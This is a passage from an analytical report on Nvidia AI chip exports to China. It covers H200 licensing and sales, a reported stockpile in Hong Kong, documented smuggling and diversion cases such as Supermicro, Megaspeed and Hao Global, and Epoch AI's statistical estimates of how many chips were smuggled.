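The available checks can't rule out a diversion large enough to matter for China. For example, Epoch tests its estimate for CoreWeave by comparing the company's electricity capacity with that of a large data centre in Abilene, Texas. This gives 734,000 H100e, against 781,000 from Epoch's main method, which is a good match for this field. But Epoch's figures imply that the five hyperscalers own roughly 11 million H100e of Nvidia chips. A 6% error, the size of the CoreWeave discrepancy, would be about 660,000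 H100e, more than all of Nvidia's official sales to Chinese customers.

The commercial argument for the premise is stronger than the statistical one. These companies have been spending enormous sums to get more chips for their own data centres, and reselling them illegally would risk a huge business for a small gain. A mistake in Nvidia's estimates of its indirect customers seems more likely than a secret resale by Microsoft, though it could still mean that many chips are attributed to the wrong customers.

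### Beijing and the H200

Selling H200s to China required permission from both the US and Chinese governments, and US permission proved easier to get. Demand did not limit sales. ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian report on Reuters' findings, describes Chinese orders for more than 2 million H200s around the end of 2025, against an Nvidia stock of about 700,000. That stock included 100,000 GH200s, which combine the chip with a CPU. The orders amounted to five times the computing power Chinese customers had officially bought since 2022.

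The price explains some of the enthusiasm. Nvidia planned to charge about $27,000 per chip, or 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight. An H20 module had cost 1.2 million yuan, so buyers would pay 25% more for nearly seven times the arithmetic performance.

Chinese officials worried that imports on this scale would hold back the country's own chip industry. In December 2025, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and what for, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The officials were considering limiting each company's imports based on how many Chinese accelerators it bought. Meanwhile, Nvidia was telling customers to expect a first delivery of 40,000 to 80,000 chips by mid-February 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*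 (2025). Nvidia did not have Beijing's approval, and the chips had not been delivered by the end of February.

Nvidia began small shipments of H200s to Chinese customers in the quarter to July 2026. It said that Chinese restrictions had limited it to shipping only a fraction of the H200s its US licences allowed. It took a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments, and had to absorb the full 25% US tariff.

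Beijing then seems to have settled on a compromise. In July, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get approval to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to The Information, cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. For inference, Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors first. This makes sense as industrial policy because it lets in foreign chips where Chinese ones are weakest and reserves much of the remaining market for domestic suppliers.

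Sales picked up sharply in the next quarter. Nvidia (2026) sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in China in the three months to 25 October, although its outlook had assumed no data-centre computing revenue from the country. Those sales made up about 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to The Financial Express (2026). One of CNA's sources said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by November.

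Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper data-centre products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason, and Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that Jensen Huang, the most vocal advocate of these exports, had lost his job as chief executive the week before. The US government had also announced tighter rules on foreign data centres the day before Kress spoke, and Nvidia was setting up a board committee on national security and export controls. Dilin Wu, an analyst quoted by CBS News, thought Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators. That is probably part of the explanation, although Beijing's limits had already made the business much smaller than Nvidia had hoped.

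Nvidia may continue selling legally to China with the RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card that complies with the export rules. CNA cites an October Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of these cards. Their combined list price was over $35 billion, about twice what Nvidia earned from the H20. If Nvidia delivers the cards and companies use them for AI, a count limited to its flagship accelerators will miss a large part of what China is buying.

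### Do the sales match the chips in Hong Kong?

CNA, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, pending permission to enter mainland China. That is far more than Nvidia's licensed sales can explain. The table assumes a price of $27,000 per H200 and treats all licensed Hopper revenue as H200 revenue.

| Item | Value | H200s |
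|---|---|---|
| Hopper shipments to China, quarter to July 2026 | Under $0.9 billion | Under 33,000 |
| Licensed Hopper sales, quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 89,000 |
| Both quarters together | Under $3.3 billion | Under 122,000 |
| Deliveries, if all ten approved buyers received 10,000 | $2.7 billion | 100,000 |
| Reported stock in Hong Kong | $16.2 billion | 600,000 |

The sales match the reported deliveries quite well, but they are too small to explain the stock at any reasonable price. The October quarter's $2.4 billion in sales is equivalent to 96,000 H200s at $25,000 each, or 80,000 at $30,000. The two quarters' revenue could account for 600,000 chips only if Nvidia had sold them for less than $5,500 each. Nvidia did not break down the $2.4 billion, so some of it may have come from H20s. If half of it did, the quarter's sales included only about 44,000 H200s.

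The simplest explanation is that Nvidia still owned the chips in Hong Kong, since unsold stock would not appear in its sales. The quantities also fit, since Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in December 2025 and seems to have delivered roughly 100,000 to China since then. But Nvidia would have had to pay about $4 billion in US tariffs (25% of $16.2 billion) on chips it had not yet sold. It would also have needed US licences for all 600,000, even to send them just to Hong Kong, and as late as August it described its licences as covering "small amounts".

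Server makers or distributors may own the chips instead. Nvidia could then have booked the sales earlier, under Taiwan or another country, without counting them as licensed sales to China. This would explain the missing revenue, but not how the chips legally reached Hong Kong. CNA's sources say that small quantities of H200s have entered China through intermediaries and indirect routes, but a stock of 600,000 is much larger than that. Alternatively, the sources may have overstated the stock or included chips that customers had ordered but Nvidia had not yet delivered.

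Mainland prices suggest that few of these chips had arrived. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $112,000 per chip, including its share of the rest of the server. A release of several hundred thousand H200s would surely have lowered the price.

Estimates of China's holdings depend heavily on who owns the chips in Hong Kong. Adding the licensed H200 sales to Epoch's figure for the period up to 2025 gives about 500,000 H100e. If Chinese companies have already bought the Hong Kong chips, the total is about 1.1 million H100e, more than half of it in storage.

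## Documented cases of Nvidia chips diverted to China

Tracing a chip after a seemingly legitimate sale takes a customs inspection, a criminal investigation or a reporter who sees the chips on sale, because Nvidia's accounts alone don't show where it went. Such cases now involve several billion dollars' worth of servers. News reports tend to call all of them smuggling, although some of the chips have not been traced to China and a few of the orders never shipped.

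### Four things a case may show

A case can establish any of four things, and each is harder to show than the one before:

- Chips are missing, because a company bought more than anyone can find.
- Someone diverted the chips from their declared buyer or destination.
- The chips reached China.
- A named user ran them.

Missing chips may be in a warehouse that inspectors didn't visit. Diverted chips may be held in a customs store in Kuala Lumpur, and chips that reach China may stay with a dealer for months.

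A case's legal status is separate from whether the chips reached China. Allegations by journalists and researchers, and charges by prosecutors, have not been proven in court, whereas a guilty plea or conviction establishes the offence. The firmest evidence below comes from guilty pleas, but even a plea may cover chips that never left the United States, because trying to export them is also a crime. A photograph of a B200 in a Shenzhen office is good evidence that the chip reached China, even if the case never goes to court.

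The table lists the main cases with their grades on both scales. Some of its chip counts come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which compiles court cases and press investigations.

| Case | Amount | How far the chips got | User | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million, including attempts | 1,776 chips reached China | Unnamed businesses | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
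| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion (about 80,000 chips) | $510 million reached China, prosecutors say | Unnamed customers | Three people charged, March 2026; one has pleaded guilty |
| Earthmade, California | Over $300 million | Reached China, prosecutors say | The Chinese government, according to the FBI | Charged, September 2026 |
| ALX Solutions, California | About 1,600 chips | Reached China, prosecutors say | Not identified | Charged, August 2025 |
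| Florida property company | 400 A100s | Reached China, prosecutors say | Not identified | Charged, November 2025 |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | About 50,000 chips | Missing | Not identified | Under investigation, no charges disclosed |
| Dealers in China, 2025 | Over $1 billion | On sale in China | Not identified | Press finding |
| Chinese universities | 56 chips | In procurement records | Universities and research institutes | Researchers' finding |
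| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | $13.4 million | Hong Kong or mainland China | Not identified | Researchers' finding |
| Malaysian seizures, 2026 | 102 servers | Stopped in transit | Destination undisclosed | Under investigation |
| Orders for a supposed Thai buyer | 1,250 servers | Never left the seller | None | Three arrests, March 2026 |

### Hao Global: a guilty plea and 1,776 chips

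Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The case became public in December, when a court unsealed the documents. According to the Justice Department, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025.

The $160 million headline figure includes attempted exports, although CyberScoop describes the plea agreement as saying that Hao Global sold $160 million of chips to Chinese businesses. Epoch, which also relies on the plea deal, counts only 1,776 chips as having reached China. At $27,000 to $35,000 a chip, $160 million would buy between 4,600 and 5,900, so perhaps a third of the chips in the headline figure arrived. The 1,776 chips are still the best-documented smuggled chips in the table.

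Prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. It also reports that the announcement came on the same day as President Trump's decision to allow sales to China of the H200, one of the two models Hsu had admitted smuggling. The H200 was therefore about to become legal to sell there with a licence.

### Supermicro: $2.5 billion ordered, $510 million traced

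The largest prosecution concerns servers from Supermicro, a California company that builds machines with Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The Justice Department alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that a Southeast Asian firm, called Company-1 in the indictment, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while acting as a front for customers in China.

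The indictment alleges that "most" of what Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction ended up in China, in a passage that Epoch quotes. Press accounts often give the full $2.5 billion of orders as the value of the chips smuggled, but the prosecutors' account implies only that more than $1.25 billion went to China. The indictment gives dates and a value for about a fifth of the total, at least $510 million of servers diverted there from late April to mid-May 2025.

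Epoch converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, assuming that half of them were B200s. At the same ratio, $510 million corresponds to about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e. Even these numbers are rough, because an FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers" when announcing the case, but $510 million would buy nearly 1,300 at $400,000 each.

The shipments came within weeks of the new licence requirement for the H20, so smugglers may have been supplying buyers who could no longer get H20s. But B200 servers were also just becoming available, and Chinese buyers would have wanted those either way.

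Supermicro's compliance team was among the first to notice a problem. It put holds on shipments and started audits as Company-1's purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The Commerce Department carried out an inspection in December 2025, but prosecutors say the servers were already gone by then.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express article *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China or prove the case against the other two defendants. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to Gerut's Fortune article *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and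 U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the people involved had deceived the company and that it had cut ties with them. Its independent directors have opened an investigation that also covers the company's broader export compliance program.

### Smaller American prosecutions

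Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, is the most recent person to face American charges. The Justice Department announced his arrest on 1 October 2026 (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Prosecutors accuse him of sending servers with A100s and H100s to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024.

The indictment draws on bank records and emails. In one order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), Lui bought 27 H100 servers from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million. A packing list shows them going to Kuala Lumpur, and an alleged co-conspirator then told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone on to China. At eight chips per server, the order contained 216 H100s at about $35,000 each.

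An email like this is strong evidence that servers arrived, but it covers less than 3% of the alleged total. Prosecutors also say that Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies based in Malaysia. The payments make a large business plausible but don't show where each server went. If the whole $300 million had been spent on H100 servers at the same price, it would have bought about 8,500 chips. The actual computing power was probably lower than that of 8,500 H100s, since some of the chips were A100s.

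The FBI alleges that Lui sold the servers to the Chinese government, but its statement doesn't name an agency. Bloomberg's account, carried by NDTV Profit as *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, refers only to buyers in China.

ALX Solutions, another company in the Los Angeles area, allegedly used similar routes. In August 2025, prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips, which Epoch estimates at about 1,600 H100s.

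The Justice Department charged four people in Florida in November 2025. Prosecutors say that 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025 through a Tampa property company used as a front. That is only 126 H100e. Gerut reports that law enforcement stopped two further attempts, one involving 10 Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other 50 H200s.

Authorities allege that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English tried to buy 750 servers, 600 of them containing controlled chips, for a supposed Thai buyer in October 2023. The order was worth $170 million. A company's compliance checks stopped the purchase, and a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed. The evidence includes the men's text messages, in one of which Zheng allegedly told Kelly not to mention China. Although this would count as a smuggling case, estimates of the number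 of chips in China should exclude it because both orders failed.

### Megaspeed: about 50,000 missing chips

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, according to the Bloomberg investigation that Epoch quotes. The hardware was worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 processors. Epoch values the missing 50,000 at about $1.7 billion. It thinks most of them were B200s, so it counts them as 111,000 H100 equivalents.

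Some of the 50,000 unaccounted-for processors may have arrived after Nvidia's count, and Megaspeed may have stored others at another site or sold them to another company in the region. These explanations would have to cover a large share of Megaspeed's imports, 37%. Still, the two figures don't show that any chips went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did. Megaspeed also seems to be a different company from Company-1 in the Supermicro case, so the two sets of chips probably don't overlap.

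The US began investigating Megaspeed before the press reported on it. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its monitoring found suspicious activity, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but neither department has disclosed any charges.

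On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other firms to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them American technology, and the government will normally deny applications. The rule cites a "significant risk" of the firms "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule does not say that a diversion occurred.

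Politics also affected the timing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained that Megaspeed was not yet on the list, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The administration has held off listing more than 100 other companies, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to the same article. Whether a company is listed is therefore weak evidence of whether it diverted chips, especially when it is not listed.

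Megaspeed's ownership is also disputed. The company began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. It took its present name in March 2023 and came under a newly formed company, Swiftdata, that November, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. The sole listed director of both companies is a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for Chinese links and found a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China.

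The Straits Times describes MSFusion, one of the blacklisted firms, as a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, but MSFusion denies any equity relationship with it, according to *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*. Another blacklisted firm, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary.

Megaspeed rejects the accusations. It calls itself a "legitimate and lawful business" and says that press reports made claims without verifiable evidence, according to Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China*. It also says it cooperated with US inspections. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to conduct what CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) calls a "comprehensive census" of its processors. The census could settle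 most of the dispute if the law firm publishes serial numbers and locations, but a total count alone would be much less useful.

Singapore's police are investigating Megaspeed and six people over possible false declarations about server purchases, which would be an offence there wherever the servers ended up. Malaysia is investigating whether anyone re-exported the chips imported for Speedmatrix. The Straits Times reports that US authorities are also investigating whether an associate of Nvidia's chief executive helped smuggle chips to China, but this remains unproven.

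Other inquiries in Asia concern thousands more chips. Epoch lists allegations about roughly 10,000 H100s worth $250 million, linked to a company called Aperia, and about 5,600 worth $140 million in another case. In November 2026, Singapore charged an executive over 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The headline describes the servers as smuggled, but the article refers to questionable purchases and servers that "may" contain Nvidia chips. If every server held eight, the total would be about 7,300 chips.

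### Chips on sale in China

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that dealers in China had sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in about three months, after the US government blocked the H20. One dealer, Gate of the Era, accounted for about $400 million. The B200 was the most sought-after model and was widely available, although it had never been legal to sell in China. Epoch estimates that the sales came to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e.

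This finding has no legal standing, but it is stronger evidence that chips reached China than most of the criminal cases provide. Epoch describes the evidence from such investigations as interviews, sale contracts and photographs of chips in China. Reporters can get this material because selling the chips is legal there, so dealers advertise. But dealers looking for customers also have an incentive to exaggerate their volume, and the $1 billion may include chips that were sold more than once.

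Some of these chips were probably in the Supermicro servers described in the New York indictment. The Financial Times repeatedly mentioned Supermicro machines among those on sale, and the dates and, roughly, the amounts overlap. Epoch estimates that dealers may charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and at that markup the indictment's $510 million would become $765 million to $1 billion. The newspaper also found Dell and Asus products, so the two sets of servers are not identical, but adding the figures together could count many chips twice.

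Earlier reporting had found a market of many small sellers. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal identified more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11 vendors. One said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

Some brokers worked on a larger scale. One who called himself William described a $120 million order, about 2,400 chips, for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia staff inspected the site to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Another broker, Mike, accounts for 4,800 chips in Epoch's list. These numbers rest largely on what brokers told reporters, so they should be given less weight than the 1,776 chips in the Hao Global plea.

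### University purchases and trade records

C4ADS searched Chinese government records for restricted chips and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 of them, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. Companies without credentials sold the chips as part of much larger contracts.

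Fifty-six chips would fill seven eight-chip servers. The finding matters because the buyers are identifiable, which is rare in this field, and because some may do military research, the use that the controls are meant to prevent. Eight good processors are too few to train a leading language model, but a small laboratory can do a lot with them in work such as simulating airflow over a wing.

Procurement records show that an institution agreed to buy a chip, but not whether it is running the chip or when the chip entered the country. A 2025 contract could be for an A100 that arrived legally in 2021. But the 56 chips averaged about $30,000 each, so most were probably newer than that.

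C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, close to the price of one of Lui's H100 servers, so these seem to be shipments of single servers, with perhaps 440 chips altogether. C4ADS thinks its totals almost certainly understate the problem, since it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. That is surely right, because larger smugglers are unlikely to be careless or unaware enough of the rules to declare restricted chips by name.

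### The Malaysian seizures

Malaysia introduced permits in 2025 for the export and transit of advanced American AI chips, under pressure from Washington. During inspections in 2026, its customs officers seized two large, falsely declared shipments in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. On 5 June they found 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. On 15 October they found another 30, worth 49.5 million ringgit, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*.

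Customs officials have not said that the servers were going to China. They said the October shipment came from one Asian country and was bound for another, but declined to name either, according to the Associated Press (2026). China is the obvious guess because of its size and the prices buyers pay there. The seizures are evidence of attempted diversion through Malaysia, but not of chips reaching China, since officers confiscated the servers on the way.

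Officials link at least five cases, worth more than 100 million ringgit in total, to the same syndicate. The two announced seizures add up to 102.4 million ringgit, so the other cases must have been small if the total is only just above 100 million. The servers in the October seizure were worth about $400,000 each, compared with about $180,000 for those in the June seizure, both at the October exchange rate. The syndicate may have moved to newer chips, but customs has not named the models.

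In 2025, Malaysian officials investigated reports that a Chinese company was using Nvidia servers in Malaysia to develop AI, and found no evidence of illicit trade.

### Did Chinese AI developers use smuggled chips?

The evidence is thinnest on which Chinese customers received the chips. The Justice Department's account of the Supermicro case mentions only customers in China, and the Hao Global documents refer to Chinese businesses. Prosecutors have little need to identify the customers, because exporting the chips without a licence is already a crime.

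DeepSeek has attracted the most suspicion. In June 2025 Reuters cited a senior US official who said that the company had large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In December The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Nvidia said that it considered the alleged scheme far-fetched and had seen nothing to substantiate it, but that it followed up every tip.

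In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek stated that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The figure is plausible for V3, but it predates the allegation about Blackwells by a year and can't confirm or refute it. Outsiders would need photographs, serial numbers or a court document to do that. The reports making the claim relied on unnamed sources, so it remains an allegation, the lowest legal grade. The claim is not absurd, given that dealers were openly selling B200s in China in mid-2025.

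The New York Times reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had used Nvidia chips at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, through an arrangement with Megaspeed and Speedmatrix. YTL Power, whose group owns the data centre, called the allegations speculative and unsubstantiated. Even if the report is correct, it describes offshore use rather than smuggling, because the chips stayed in Malaysia.

### Nvidia's denials and the record

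In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. He said a rack-sized Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody could carry one off in a backpack.

Later evidence has undermined that statement. Prosecutors now say that at least $510 million worth of hardware was diverted in roughly the same weeks, and the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed that same month. Huang may not have known about either when he spoke, but American newspapers had been interviewing dealers in restricted chips since the previous summer. His point about weight was true of the largest systems, but it was largely irrelevant because most of the documented cases involve ordinary servers, which freight companies routinely ship.

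Nvidia has more recently accepted that people divert its chips, but argues that they gain little by it. A spokesperson told Gerut that diversion was "a recipe for failure" because Nvidia provides no service or support for such systems, and that enforcement was "rigorous and effective". After Lui's arrest in October 2026, Nvidia said that smuggling was "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically".

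The economic argument is hard to believe. Dealers in China have charged far more than the manufacturer's price, and buyers have kept paying. Greg Thomas, whose company ChainSentry monitors the grey market in chips, told Gerut that the money was "just too good". The technical argument is more reasonable, because a large cluster needs software updates and spare parts, and a buyer who can't call Nvidia will lose some computing time. No published figures show how much, though buyers who pay double for a B200 presumably expect it to work.

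Enforcement has sometimes worked. Compliance checks stopped the $170 million Thai order, and Malaysian customs seized 102 servers. Nvidia says its due diligence has helped to bring prosecutions. It also stopped selling to Megaspeed, but only after investigators had asked for its records and Megaspeed had become the largest buyer of its chips in Southeast Asia. Bessent asked publicly whether Nvidia had known its client and made a robust effort to prevent leakage. Nvidia's internal investigation continues under Huang, who returned as chief executive on 23 November 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

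The penalties may fairly be called "rigorous", since the main charge against the Supermicro defendants carries up to 20 years in prison, but enforcement is much harder to call "effective" because the charges came long after the shipments. Prosecutors charged the Supermicro defendants ten months after the spring 2025 shipments, and they charged Lui in 2026 over servers that left in 2023 and 2024. A server that reached China in 2023 could have run for most of its useful life before anyone in Los Angeles was arrested.

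## Estimates of how many Nvidia chips were smuggled

Court cases and press investigations cover only the smuggling that somebody noticed, so analysts who want a total have to estimate how much went unnoticed. For example, if investigators have found 100 smuggled servers and normally find one in four, smugglers probably moved about 400, but nobody can observe that detection rate directly. The other approach is to multiply the number of dealers openly selling restricted chips in China by the number of chips each one sells.

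In April 2026, Epoch AI used both methods to estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. The modeller gives each uncertain quantity a range of possible values. A computer then picks a random value from each range and calculates the total, many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval leaves out the highest and lowest 5%. The width of this interval depends mostly on the modeller's judgement of how uncertain the inputs are, unlike an opinion poll's margin of error, which depends on sample size.

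### From allegations to a total

The first half of Epoch's model starts outside China, with a list of alleged diversions totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, excluding attempts known to have failed. The Supermicro servers (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed's missing processors (111,000 H100e) make up 89% of that computing power, so errors in the other ten cases would have little effect on the total.

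Epoch then makes three adjustments:

- **Arrival in China.** It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers got there. For Megaspeed, it allows anything from none of the 50,000 missing processors to all of them.
- **Accuracy of the reports.** It assumes that about 80% of what remains is true, with a 90% range of 61–94%.
- **Detection.** It divides the result by the share of smuggling that has come to light, which it puts at about 25%.

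The detection rate matters most, and Epoch gives two different estimates of it. The main text gives a median of 25% and a 90% range of 10–80%, while a footnote gives a median of 24.5% and a 90% range of 10–60%.

Epoch based the central value partly on research that estimated detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier deals. A chip broker's emails and bank records may reveal two years of shipments, whereas intercepting a parcel of drugs exposes only that parcel.

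That is a reasonable argument for a higher rate than for drugs, but it doesn't give much support to 25% specifically. Tax authorities can estimate how much they usually miss by auditing a random sample of returns, but no one has published anything similar for exported servers. The rate may also depend on a scheme's size, because a scheme worth billions involves many more employees, auditors and bank transfers that could expose it than the sale of a single server does. If the biggest schemes are the most likely to be discovered, the hidden ones are mostly small, and dividing the list's total by 25% gives too high an estimate.

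The public learns about smuggling investigations late. US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not describe their inquiry in detail until November 2026, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. They said then that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration. Other inquiries may still be secret, so officials may know of more smuggling than the public record shows.

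### The calculation with single numbers

Using one value for each input shows how much the estimate depends on the detection rate. The middle column counts 80% of the 282,000 H100e of allegations, the share assumed to be accurate, which gives 226,000. The right-hand column also counts only three-quarters of the Supermicro servers and half of Megaspeed's missing chips, the midpoints of Epoch's ranges. This reduces the allegations to 191,000 H100e, or 153,000 after the same 80% adjustment for accuracy.

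| Detection rate | Total with the accuracy discount only (H100e) | Total with both discounts (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,260,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 902,000 | 612,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 | 191,000 |

Epoch's published median for this half of the model is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The median is well below 902,000 mainly because Epoch doubts that all the Supermicro and Megaspeed chips reached China. The remaining gap, between 612,000 and 530,000, presumably comes from how Epoch weights the values within each range. For example, it may consider a low number of diverted Megaspeed chips more likely than a high one.

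The right-hand column also nearly reproduces Epoch's published interval. Raising the detection rate from 10% to 80% divides the total by eight, and the top of Epoch's interval is about nine times the bottom. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, the input with the least evidence behind it. The discrepancy between the two detection ranges affects only the low end of the estimate, which would be 255,000 at a 60% rate instead of 191,000 at 80%.

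Epoch says it is "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, but its diversion estimate alone doesn't justify that much confidence. A lognormal curve (a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail) fitted to the estimate's published median and interval gives about a one-in-five chance that the total is below 300,000. Much of Epoch's confidence must therefore come from the resale evidence.

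### What a new case does to the total

In November 2026, after Epoch published its model, The Information alleged that a network of companies had helped move about 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, the chips were H100s, H200s and some A100s, and Reuters could not verify the report.

If it is true, the new chips may be some of the roughly 459,000 H100e of smuggling that the model already assumed was hidden. In the simplified version, the total would then stay at 612,000 H100e, and the detection rate would rise from 25% to 64%. The more obvious update, adding the new chips to the list and dividing by 25% again, would raise the total to almost 1.6 million H100e.

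The second approach is a better starting point, because finding smuggling that the model already predicted is not a reason to quadruple the estimate. But a discovery this large should raise the estimate somewhat, because such a discovery is more likely if a lot of smuggling remains hidden.

The estimates also overlap, because the alleged network included Megaspeed, whose missing chips are already on Epoch's list. The import figures are hard to reconcile too. C4ADS (2026) cites $4.6 billion for Megaspeed's imports from 2022 to 2025. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*, citing the Financial Times, gives the same $4.6 billion for a single subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in about one year. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* reports that $4.6 billion went through Megaspeed and another $2 billion through Speedmatrix.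 Depending on how these figures overlap, the two companies together imported between $4.6 billion and $9.2 billion of hardware.

### Counting dealers

The resale half of Epoch AI's model estimates the size of the market in China, regardless of how the chips left the supply chain. For 2024, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For 2025, it widens the vendor range to 20 to 200, because reporters published fewer counts that year and the market could have grown or shrunk.

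Multiplying the midpoints for 2024 gives about 75 vendors × 1,560 chips, or roughly 118,000 chips, using geometric midpoints because the ranges are so skewed. Epoch estimates that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these vendors and that buyers arrange the rest themselves, so the total is 118,000 ÷ 0.82, or about 144,000.

A few very large vendors could raise that total considerably. If sales per vendor follow a lognormal distribution, the mean is about 2,700 chips, far above the median, and 75 vendors with average sales would bring the adjusted total to nearly 250,000. The lower total is the better guide if all vendors' sales rise and fall together, and the higher one is better if their sales vary independently. Epoch assumes a mixture of the two, so its result should fall in between.

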